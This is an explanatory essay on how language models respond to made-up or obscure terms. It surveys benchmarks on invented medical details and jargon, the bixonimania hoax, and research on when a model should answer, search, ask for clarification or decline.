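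In April 2025, people noticed that they could type a made-up saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation. The explanations came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. The best-known saying was "You can't lick a badger twice", which AI Overviews took to mean that you can't deceive someone a second time after tricking them once, according to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*. Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got the explanation that even a harmless and well-intentioned person can't stop a large, destructive force.

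Orland (2025) partly defended AI Overviews in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, an article on the news site Ars Technica. He accepted that probably nobody had said the badger sentence before that month, but he thought some of the explanations were fair interpretations. The mistake was presenting them as established usage.

That seems right, since anyone who read the badger sentence in a novel would probably draw much the same moral. But telling a user what "the saying" means implies that people use it that way, and nobody did. If an explanation of an idiom is correct because it matches how a community uses the phrase, this one had no usage to match. The model could have fixed this by adding a sentence saying that the phrase did not seem to be an established idiom.

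### Invented tests and diseases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested models on invented details in medicine, where a wrong answer could hurt someone. They wrote 300 short descriptions of patients, had physicians check them, and put one invented detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* mentions a test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

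Six models responded to the descriptions under three conditions: default settings, an added caution, and temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. This produced 5,400 responses. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a response failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it, or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail as possibly wrong, or left it out.

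Medical Economics reports failure rates of 50% to 82.7% under default settings, although GPT-4o, which it names as the best model, failed 53% of the time. A distilled version of DeepSeek performed worst. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, which suggests that the false explanations were likely outputs and not just unlucky samples.

The caution helped much more. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a one-line reminder to the model that the information might be inaccurate. Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on a newer model (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). The table gives the failure rates.

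| | Default settings | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in the later test | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default and much better with the caution. This suggests that GPT-5 could often pick out the suspicious detail but did not act on this without a reminder, since a general caution doesn't reveal which detail is invented. The caution may instead have made it doubt unfamiliar details in general. To rule that out, a tester would have to include patients with real but obscure test results. Even "neurostatin" is not purely invented, since neuroscientists use the word for a molecule that slows the growth of certain brain cells.

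*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, AAAI) is a larger medical benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted traps in conversations between patients and an assistant, and wrote misleading questions about case reports. Sixty physicians checked the results. One question is about what the "CRHI" would be for a patient's tumour and how it should guide treatment, although no such index exists.

Claude 4 Sonnet failed the fewest marking criteria (29.1%) and Qwen3-235B the most (59.0%). These rates cover all 14 kinds of trap in the benchmark, including outdated guidelines and unsafe recommendations as well as invented terms. In the conversations, most models failed especially often when the trap was an invented drug, disease, test or source, while Claude's failure rate was low for every kind of trap.

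These models are now out of date, but somewhat newer ones have the same weakness. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics without letting them search the web. In 45 of the questions they included something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42.2% of its answers to these questions, and Llama 3.3 in only 8.9%. (A program looked for 36 patterns of wording that signal doubt, so the figures are rough.)

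About a quarter of the answers to these 45 questions contained something that could have changed a patient's treatment, such as a detailed account of a made-up protocol. The rate was similar whether the invented thing was the subject of the question (29.0%) or a detail within a realistic one (24.8%).

### Asking what a term means and whether it exists

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. Examples are "hemophilia lymphoma", "levamisole dermatitis" and "entermolecule chemistry" (from "nuclear chemistry"). They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Web searches on a subset suggested that 4.6% might exist, but leaving these out did not change the findings.

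Jung and Gonen tested 23 models. Some of their questions asked whether a term existed, while others took its existence for granted. The table gives results for five of the models on about 1,000 invented terms. Each figure is the percentage of responses in which the model neither declined to answer nor said that it didn't know.

| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
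| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6.3% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 41.6% when asked what they meant. So for roughly a third of the terms, it gave a meaning for something it would not have called real if asked. Some of these explanations may have been reasonable, since anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug can work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would be. But Jung and Gonen counted a model as abstaining when it broke a term into its parts to guess the meaning, so the failures should mostly be cases where the model presented its reading as fact, as AI Overviews did with the badger.

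Someone who asks what a word means usually assumes the word is real, and the models seem to answer as if it is. This fits the results with GPT-5, where one line of caution made a large difference.

Larger models were not reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained 50.9% of the invented terms, almost twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on a field's texts had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 answered 47% of the questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But a legal version of Mistral answered 90% of the questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version.

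Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* covers a wider range of nonsense. It has 100 questions that use real jargon from fields such as law, medicine and software but make no sense. One of its 13 techniques is to ask about a plausible framework that doesn't exist. According to Arena, a site that ranks AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later version, rejected 37%. In May 2026, Gostev added a chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. All three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

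The benchmark is strict about what counts as a rejection. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* describes an answer in which Gemini 2.0 Flash said that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three grading models gave the answer zero. The answer was more honest than one that presented the term as established, but a user might still have used the scoring system. About 6% of the failing answers contained an explicit sign that the model had noticed something wrong, so strict marking explains only a small part of the low scores.

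It is less clear whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Arena reports that it often made models worse at rejecting nonsense. The critique attributes this partly to the marking, because reasoning led many models to write longer answers in which any objection carried less weight. Jung and Gonen found that the reasoning models they tested explained invented terms more often than most of the others. They also cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark of many kinds of unanswerable question, which found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. But one model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, answered fewer questions about invented terms when it reasoned for longer.

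### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines language models with sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's activity into features. Some of these features indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

By changing these features, the researchers changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. They had trained their tools on the base model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot, so they suggest that chat training used an existing mechanism. The features also disrupt the parts of the network that usually carry facts about an entity forward to the point where the model produces its answer.

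Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, because features that favoured declining were active for questions in general. A familiar name activated other features that suppressed them. With an unfamiliar name, the default stayed in place and the model responded that it did not know the person. This can go wrong when the name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact. For example, it may credit a researcher whose name it recognises with a paper they did not write.

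Invented terms that contain real words may have a similar effect. "Levamisole" and "dermatitis" are probably both familiar to a large model, which may be enough to suppress the default even though the combination is new. This is a guess, because these experiments were mostly about the names of people and works.

Familiarity helps even less with in-jokes and slang. Features that track familiarity don't indicate that a group may mean something else by a word the model recognises, such as "bear" or "pull".

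### Marks for guessing

A model may also detect that a term is unfamiliar and answer anyway, because its training rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing hard exam questions. If a student gets one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, she will score higher on average by guessing than by leaving a blank, however small her chance of being right.

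Now suppose she loses c marks for a wrong answer. The expected value of a guess is p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If she loses three marks for a wrong answer, she should answer only when she is more than 75% sure.

Most tests of language models have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and MATH. It adds that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

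This explains why models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues trace the false statements themselves to the earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If it can't distinguish facts from plausible errors on some subject, it will produce some of each. They argue that the only remedy for the guessing is to change how existing benchmarks score answers, because those benchmarks dominate the leaderboards and more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

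"Only" may be too strong, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's large lead on Gostev's questions suggests that developers can train models to challenge nonsense even while most benchmarks reward guessing.

Users can't easily tell which answers are guesses by how sure they sound. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, but so were 40.2% of the unhedged ones. An answer's wording scored 0.56 as a way of separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

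Some of the questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out what they were about, so a model that answered had to choose what they referred to. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time. The model first stated its assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers. A question about a forum's running joke is often incomplete in the same way, because the user may not say which forum she means.

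### Real terms that look invented

Jung and Gonen also tested real terms, because a model could get a perfect score on invented ones by declining to explain anything. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the best at declining to explain invented terms, but they also tended to decline more often on common real terms. Part of their success seems to come from declining more often in general.

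The problem is worse for rare terms, which Jung and Gonen define as those with no more than 15 matches in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of term, abstention rates for invented terms correlated strongly with those for rare terms (0.78) but only weakly with those for common ones (0.31), though this doesn't show that the rates were equal. When models did abstain, they also did so in much the same ways for rare terms as for invented ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that testers can use invented terms as a stand-in for rare ones. A user who asks about a real but obscure term may therefore find that the model treats it much like an invented one.

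Most of the terms people ask about are presumably real, so even a model that is good at spotting invented terms can decline to explain more real terms than invented ones. Suppose users ask a model about 1,000 obscure terms, of which 20 are invented, and it declines to explain 90% of the invented terms and 10% of the real ones. It will decline 18 invented terms and 98 real ones, so about five out of six of the terms it declines to explain are real. The model should therefore say that it doesn't recognise a term, which is true in either case, rather than that the term doesn't exist.

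A model that declines to explain an invented term can still make false claims in the rest of its answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had abstained, and found false or made-up claims about related things in 17.2% of them. A model can also replace an invented term with a real one that looks similar and explain that instead. For example, it might explain "death-inducing signaling complex" when the user asked about "deathinducing excitation". The user could easily miss the switch and think the explanation applies to the original term.

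Searching the web can help. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots that search before answering often decline to explain invented terms, probably because they find no matches. This works only until someone writes about the term as if it were real, as happened with bixonimania, the made-up disease in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. A model that searches may also mistake a rare real term for an invented one if the people who use it have written too little for a search to find.

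## Whether looking a term up reaches the right experts

A search engine returns whatever pages match the query, and anybody can write a page. Looking up "arthritis" works well because doctors have written so much about it. For an obscure term, the only matching pages may come from people who misunderstood it, or from one person who made it up, as with bixonimania.

### A disease with a single source

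In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition to see whether chatbots would present it as real. Blue light from screens supposedly made people's eyes sore and itchy and darkened their eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team put out two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review.

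The papers on the made-up disease contained several clues that they were fake. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) mentions a lead author whose name roughly means "the lying loser", and thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. One paper included the words "this entire paper is made up". The disease's name was also a clue. Osmanovic Thunström explains in ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026) that no eye condition would be called a mania, because that is a psychiatric term.

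On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Around the same time, Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions about the word itself and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids, so a user could learn the term without asking about it.

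The two preprints are dated 26 April and 6 May, so neither was online when Copilot gave its answer. Most accounts of the episode still blame the chatbots for missing the jokes in the papers, and KevinMD dates the paper to 15 March. The blog posts began in mid-March. Copilot's model had probably not been trained on posts only a month old, so Copilot probably found them by searching. If so, the possible warning signs were the disease's odd name and the fact that nobody else had ever written about it, not the papers' joke about Starfleet Academy.

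The preprints later misled people too. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles under the eyes. All three worked in a hospital dermatology department, and their paper appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, so the name "bixonimania" is a less reliable warning to doctors than its inventor hoped. The disease may have seemed more plausible to them because it fitted their data. Their patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild ones averaged 3.1.

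*Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, after the journal *Nature* asked about it. The retraction notice cited "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

Chatbots were still giving mixed answers that month. ChatGPT said that bixonimania was probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it treated the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information, which may be true on average but does not explain two opposite answers within days. Other chatbots called the condition "not widely recognized" or a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis". The second phrase is close to what Banchhor and colleagues had written, so by then a model could have cited a peer-reviewed article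 for it.

The right answer has since changed. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, other outlets followed, and "bixonimania" is now an established name for a hoax. A model that looks the word up today should find many independent writers who use it that way, so replying that no such term exists would be a mistake.

### False claims in clinical prose

The way a page is written may affect whether a model repeats a false claim it finds there. Mahmud Omar and colleagues examined this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

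Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds of text that contained the false claims. The first was real hospital discharge notes, and physicians had added one false recommendation to each. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The second was health myths from Reddit, and the third was 300 short patient scenarios that physicians had written. The models had to judge whether the text contained anything medically wrong. In some versions the question was neutral, and others included a bad argument for the claim, such as that many people supported it.

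The table combines figures from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, and Science-Based Medicine.

| | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Discharge notes, neutral question | 46.1% |
| Reddit posts, neutral question | 8.9% |
| All texts, neutral question | 32% |
| All texts, a senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All texts, many people support the claim | about 12% |

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that models go more by how a claim is written than by whether it is correct. The first two rows seem to support this, but they differ in their claims as well as their style. People have had years to debunk the myths that circulate on Reddit, while physicians made up the false recommendations for the test, and one of these, a glass of cold milk, doesn't sound outlandish. Physicians also wrote the false claims in the 300 scenarios, but the models accepted few of them.

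The clinician's endorsement is a fairer test because the claim stays the same. It raised acceptance by only three percentage points. Medical authority therefore seems to have some effect, but the gap between 46.1% and 8.9% probably exaggerates it. The models also had to accept or reject each claim, with no option to express doubt.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the worst model accepted 63.6%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones. All of these models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

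In the last row of the table, models became more sceptical when they read that many people supported a claim. That is sensible for a claim about treating a bleeding oesophagus, but for a slang term, agreement among members of the group that uses it is the best evidence of what it means. A model that treated popular support as a warning sign in every subject would discount this evidence.

### What marks expert usage

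A phrase can be common without being the accepted one. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) suggests three signs that a way of using language has become a norm in some practice. People correct those who depart from it, expect one another to follow it, and write it into things like style guides and templates. A model can look for these signs in the sources it finds. A reviewer's objection that an author has misused "bootstrap" is better evidence of what statisticians mean by it than several pages that merely contain the word.

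It also matters whether the people using a term learned it independently. In May 2024, a search for "bixonimania" could have found two blog posts and two papers, all by the same team. If a page using a disease's name is ten times as likely to appear when doctors recognise the disease as when they don't, four pages by unconnected writers multiply the odds that doctors recognise it by 10,000. Four pages by one team multiply those odds by only about ten, because a team that has decided to promote the name can be expected to produce the other three pages. The article by Banchhor and colleagues adds little evidence, since it relied on a preprint. To count independent users, a model has to check where each page's writer learned the term.

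The text that introduced a term is especially useful for named techniques like the bootstrap. But anyone can introduce a term, and a founding text can't show that others adopted it. It also can't show that a disease or species exists. In 1969, an Austrian entomology journal published a description of a new flea from Nepal by "Otto Suteminn". Three years later, a flea specialist at the Natural History Museum in London revealed that both the flea and the author were invented. A model looking up the flea in 1970 would have found the description but no correction.

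The texts that introduced a term are still worth reading, because accounts of them can be wrong. Anyone who read the bixonimania preprints would have learned that they were made up, and their dates show an error in the common story about what the chatbots had missed.

Official glossaries and standards are often the safest source for a profession's usage. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases gives doctors in different countries a common list of diagnoses. Its editors decide which names to include, so it is closer to what a user needs than a clinical trial that happens to mention a name. But standards take years to revise, so a new term's absence from one is only weak evidence against it.

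A slang glossary can be worse than none. In 1992, *The New York Times* printed a list of "grunge speak", supposedly the slang of Seattle's rock scene, but an employee of the record label Sub Pop had made the words up. Checking credentials would not have revealed the problem, because the newspaper was reputable and its informant belonged to the scene. The list gave no evidence that people in Seattle used the words with each other. A few ordinary conversations between fans would have been better evidence, provided the fans had not already read the list.

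### Experts who disagree

Sometimes a search reaches the right experts and finds that they have not agreed on a term. Periorbital melanosis is a real diagnosis, but Banchhor and colleagues call it "ill-defined" and list five other names for it. They also sort their patients in two ways, and each has a category called "shadow". One describes what the doctor can see on the face, such as a shadow or a hollow under the eye. The other sorts patients by type, such as darkening that follows inflammation or comes from blood vessels. By the first method, 79 of the 250 patients had a shadow, sometimes along with other features. By the second, only seven were of the shadow type. A model that looked up what share of cases involve shadow could find either 32% or 3% in the same article. (The journal's stated reason for the retraction was the references, not these counts.)

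The experts may be hard to find. Banchhor and colleagues compare roughly 100 indexed articles on the condition with 150 million search results on treatments for dark circles. Most of those results presumably come from people selling or seeking treatments, so a model that adopted the most common usage in them would be following those people rather than the experts.

When specialists use a term in different ways, a language model should report the different uses and who uses each. It would be wrong to present one group's definition as the profession's. If the profession has not decided whether the word covers a borderline case, there may be no fact for a better search to find.

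### The vote on Pluto

From 1930 until 2006, astronomers generally counted Pluto as the ninth planet. In August 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto does not meet the last condition.

After finding other objects like Pluto beyond Neptune, astronomers had to decide which objects to call planets, much as doctors decide what counts as arthritis. This was a choice about usage rather than a discovery like the finding that whales are mammals, so a 1985 textbook that lists nine planets was correct by the usage of its time. The older count is hard for a model to reject because it appears in decades of good astronomical writing by independent experts and was repeated in standard reference works. Only the dates of these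 sources show that the count is outdated.

The newest definition of a term is not always the one a user needs. Someone reading a 1985 astronomy textbook needs to know what its author meant by "planet". The International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote set the official definition of the word, but some planetary scientists reject it, including Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto.

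It has even less authority over other communities. Astrologers count Pluto, the Sun and the Moon as planets. If a user asks which planets are in the seventh house of her birth chart, a model should count the Moon as a planet but take its position from astronomers.

### A community that rejects outsiders' definitions

Audiologists measure deafness by how loud a sound must be for a person to hear it. Many people who use sign language write "Deaf" with a capital D for members of a community with its own language and culture, and reject the idea that being Deaf is a medical defect. Someone with moderate hearing loss who grew up signing may be Deaf in this sense, while someone who lost all her hearing at 70 usually is not.

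A search about deafness will find many medical pages by well-qualified authors. These authors are reliable on hearing loss but have no special authority over who belongs to the Deaf community. A model needs to learn that from what Deaf people have written for one another. Medical usage is still appropriate in a clinic, where a patient who asks about her hearing test needs the audiologist's sense of "deaf".

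Unlike the two meanings of "bat", the medical and cultural definitions of "deaf" are in dispute, because many Deaf people object to the medical description itself and not just to confusion between the two senses. A model that gives only the audiologists' definition takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without the user noticing. It can avoid this by naming the group whose definition it is giving. Members of the Deaf community also disagree among themselves, for example about whether the hearing children of Deaf parents belong to it, so one activist's page may express a view that other members reject.

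### When models' answers become part of the usage

Everything so far assumes that a community's usage already exists for a model to find. Liapis and Panagopoulos consider how that usage changes when people reuse what models have written, a process they call recursive semantic normalization. A model proposes a wording, people choose it over the alternatives, and it stays in circulation, where other people and later models encounter it. If nobody adopts the wording, or people use it once and drop it, usage doesn't change. Any effect also has to be measured against how the language would have changed anyway.

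Small effects could add up. Suppose that everyone in a field starts with the right definition of a term, and that each year 5% of those who still have it switch to a model's wrong one. If nobody switches back, 40% will have the wrong definition after ten years, and more than half after 14. Now suppose that experts also correct 20% of the mistaken people each year. The share with the wrong definition will level off at 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the spread of a wrong definition depends on whether experts keep correcting people.

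There is good evidence for the first steps of this process. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year models had helped write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases. Another study found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech, and that people pick up a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. People can also come to avoid such words. "Delve" became much less common in the abstracts of new scientific papers after it became known as a word ChatGPT often uses.

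But using a word more often does not change what it means. There is some early evidence that models make people's phrasing more alike, and experiments show that writing with a model can shift people's arguments, though mostly within a single session. Liapis and Panagopoulos list no evidence that models change definitions, and call the idea a hypothesis. They also know of no systematic evidence that wording from models has become a norm that people enforce. The claim that chatbots are changing what communities mean by their terms is therefore still a conjecture.

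Bixonimania is close to an example, but not a conclusive one. A chatbot may have suggested the reference to Banchhor and colleagues, or they may have found the preprint through an ordinary search. The journal also withdrew their article after only 16 months, so the error was eventually corrected, although a reporter had to ask about it first.

Even if definitions stay the same, reusing a model's wording makes expert usage harder to recognise. Liapis and Panagopoulos call it "provenance laundering" when someone adopts a model's wording as her own. Readers then judge the wording by how much they trust her, and may not know that a model produced it. Ten people who ask the same chatbot about a term and then write about it will look like ten independent users of the term. If a hospital copies the chatbot's definition into its glossary, the definition also gains an official source.

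Some reference sources already contain text written by models. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises the bixonimania affair in a paragraph marked as AI-generated. The paragraph is broadly accurate, but it mentions the fake papers and not the blog posts that came first. Readers can see from the label where the wording came from, but someone who copies the paragraph into another article may well leave the label out.

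Older texts avoid this problem. No chatbot influenced Efron's 1979 paper or the statistics textbooks of the 1990s, so a model can use them to check what people now write about the bootstrap. A term coined last month has no such texts, so a model may have to rely on the person who coined it and the few people who can be seen using it with one another.

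## When to answer, search, ask or decline

Suppose a student asks a chatbot, "How do I get started with Bootstrap?" She may mean Efron's statistical method or the free toolkit that web designers use to lay out pages. Searching won't settle which one she means, because there are good pages about both, but she could answer a clarifying question in one word.

A model that is unsure about a term may be missing any of three pieces of information:

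- Which sense the user intends. Usually only she can say.
- What the community means by the term. A search can often find this out. The user probably can't help, since she may be asking because she doesn't know.
- Whether any community uses the term at all. A search may find nothing, and the model should then tell her so.

One request can involve asking, searching and declining. If someone wants a running joke from "the forum" explained, the model has to ask which forum she means before it searches, because otherwise the search would probably be wasted. It then has to search that forum's posts and tell her if the joke doesn't appear in them.

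Users can't always name the sense they intend. Someone who has just come across a word in an article may not know that it has more than one sense, but she can say where she saw it, and that is often enough to identify the sense she needs.

### What a search is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows when a model should search. Let B be the value to the user of a right answer, C the cost of a wrong one, and s the cost of a search. Let p be the model's chance of being right from memory, and q its chance after searching. On average, the two choices are worth:

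- answering from memory: pB − (1 − p)C
- searching first: qB − (1 − q)C − s

Subtracting the first from the second shows that searching is better when (q − p)(B + C) > s.

As an invented example, let B = 1, C = 4 and s = 0.2, so a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. A search is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than four percentage points.

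For an obscure named technique, p might be 0.6 and q 0.9. Answering from memory is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 4, or −1, and searching first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 − 0.2, or 0.3, so the model should search. For a familiar term like "arthritis", p might be 0.97 and q 0.98. Answering from memory is then worth 0.85 and searching first 0.70, so the model should answer without searching.

If declining scores zero, answering from memory is better than declining only when p is above 0.8. Kalai and colleagues derived this threshold for guessing when a wrong answer loses four marks. For the obscure technique, declining is better than guessing, but searching is better than either.

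Higher stakes can change the choice even if the model is just as likely to be right. Suppose a patient wants to know whether two names on her medicine boxes refer to the same drug, and a wrong answer is worth −50. With p still at 0.97 and q at 0.98, answering from memory is worth −0.53 and searching −0.22, so declining and sending her to a pharmacist is better than either.

### When a search finds nothing

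The rule assumes that the model answers after every search, but the model could do better by declining when a search finds nothing useful. Suppose that 80% of searches for obscure techniques find a good source, after which the model is right 98% of the time. The other 20% find nothing useful, and the model is then right 58% of the time, so q is still 0.9. If the model declines after those failed searches, searching is worth 0.52 instead of 0.30.

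The model should also tell the user that the search found nothing, but not that the term is made up. Most terms that a search can't find are probably real, as are most terms that a model doesn't recognise. If 20 of every 1,000 obscure terms are invented, and a search finds a page for 95% of the real ones and none of the invented ones, about seven in ten of the terms it can't find are real. For private jokes, a search might find only 30% of the real ones, which would raise that share to 97%.

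A reply such as "I searched medical sites and found nobody using this term" also shows the user where the model has already looked, so she can look elsewhere or ask whoever used the term.

### When only the user can say

Suppose the model assigns a 55% chance to the student meaning the statistical method and a 45% chance to her meaning the web toolkit, and can explain either one fully. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −4, answering about the likelier meaning is worth 0.55 − 0.45 × 4, or −1.25. Searching first lowers that to −1.45, because it takes time and the web can't show which one she means. If asking her subtracts 0.3 for her time and patience, and her reply makes her meaning clear, asking is worth 0.7.

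The table compares the four choices for all three examples. The entries for the two terms with only one likely sense apply when the user knows nothing that would help.

| | Answer | Search first | Ask first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure technique | −1.00 | 0.30 | −1.30 | 0 |
| Familiar term | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Two senses, 55% and 45% | −1.25 | −1.45 | 0.70 | 0 |

The model can also answer for both senses. If the student only wants to know what Bootstrap is, the model can explain each sense in a sentence. This is better than asking her which she means, because she has only one extra sentence to read. If she wants a full tutorial or working code, preparing both may take much longer than asking.

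For most ambiguous words, one sense is more dominant than in this case. With these penalties, asking is better than answering only when the most likely sense has a probability below 94%. A model that asked about every word with two dictionary entries would ask far too often.

### Questions that would change the answer

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of this calculation, called REVOIR. A language model first proposes several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts possible questions, simulates how the user would reply if she wanted each of those things, and estimates how much each reply would improve its response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering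 it.

An older approach is to ask the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user. This can produce useless questions. If someone asks what "arthritis" means, learning whether she read the word in a British or an American newspaper would remove some uncertainty but wouldn't change the answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the approaches on 2,000 ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave about equally correct answers but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained further on when to ask. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It did about six points better than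 a system that always asked, so some of its advantage must come from making better use of the replies.

More reasoning did not make ordinary models ask more questions. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification once its reasoning effort was above the low setting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think that models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they have understood the request. That would be a problem with community-fixed terms, because even a long and careful answer does not help if it is about the wrong sense.

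REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct an answer afterwards, because a wrong first attempt then did little harm. This makes sense for the student with two Bootstraps. If the model starts explaining web pages, she will see at once that it has picked the wrong one. But if it picks the right Bootstrap and describes it wrongly, she can't correct it, because she doesn't yet know how it works. The model should therefore count on corrections only for mistakes the user can notice, and only before anyone has acted on the answer.

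Language models simulated the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users about which answers to accept in 72 of 89 cases, but a simulated user doesn't lose interest and leave, as a real one might. If a fifth of real users left without replying, the value of asking the student would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, which is still better than guessing or declining.

REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a question that seems to have little value can be useful because the reply makes a better second question possible. For example, the reply to "Where did you see this word?" may not reveal what the word means, but the model can often use it to identify which community to search or ask about next.

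### How often models search

Models differ greatly in how readily they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models that could either search or answer directly. They also reran each model, with search turned off, on the prompts for which it had searched. Another language model scored the factuality of each response on a scale up to 5.

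| | Prompts searched | Score with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts the model chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Searching made the responses of three of the models more factual. Claude gained the least from searching, although it searched the most. Its responses became more complete but slightly less factual, so q may have been no higher than p on many of the prompts where it searched. The scores are rough, since the scoring model and the human annotators were within one point of each other only 67–77% of the time.

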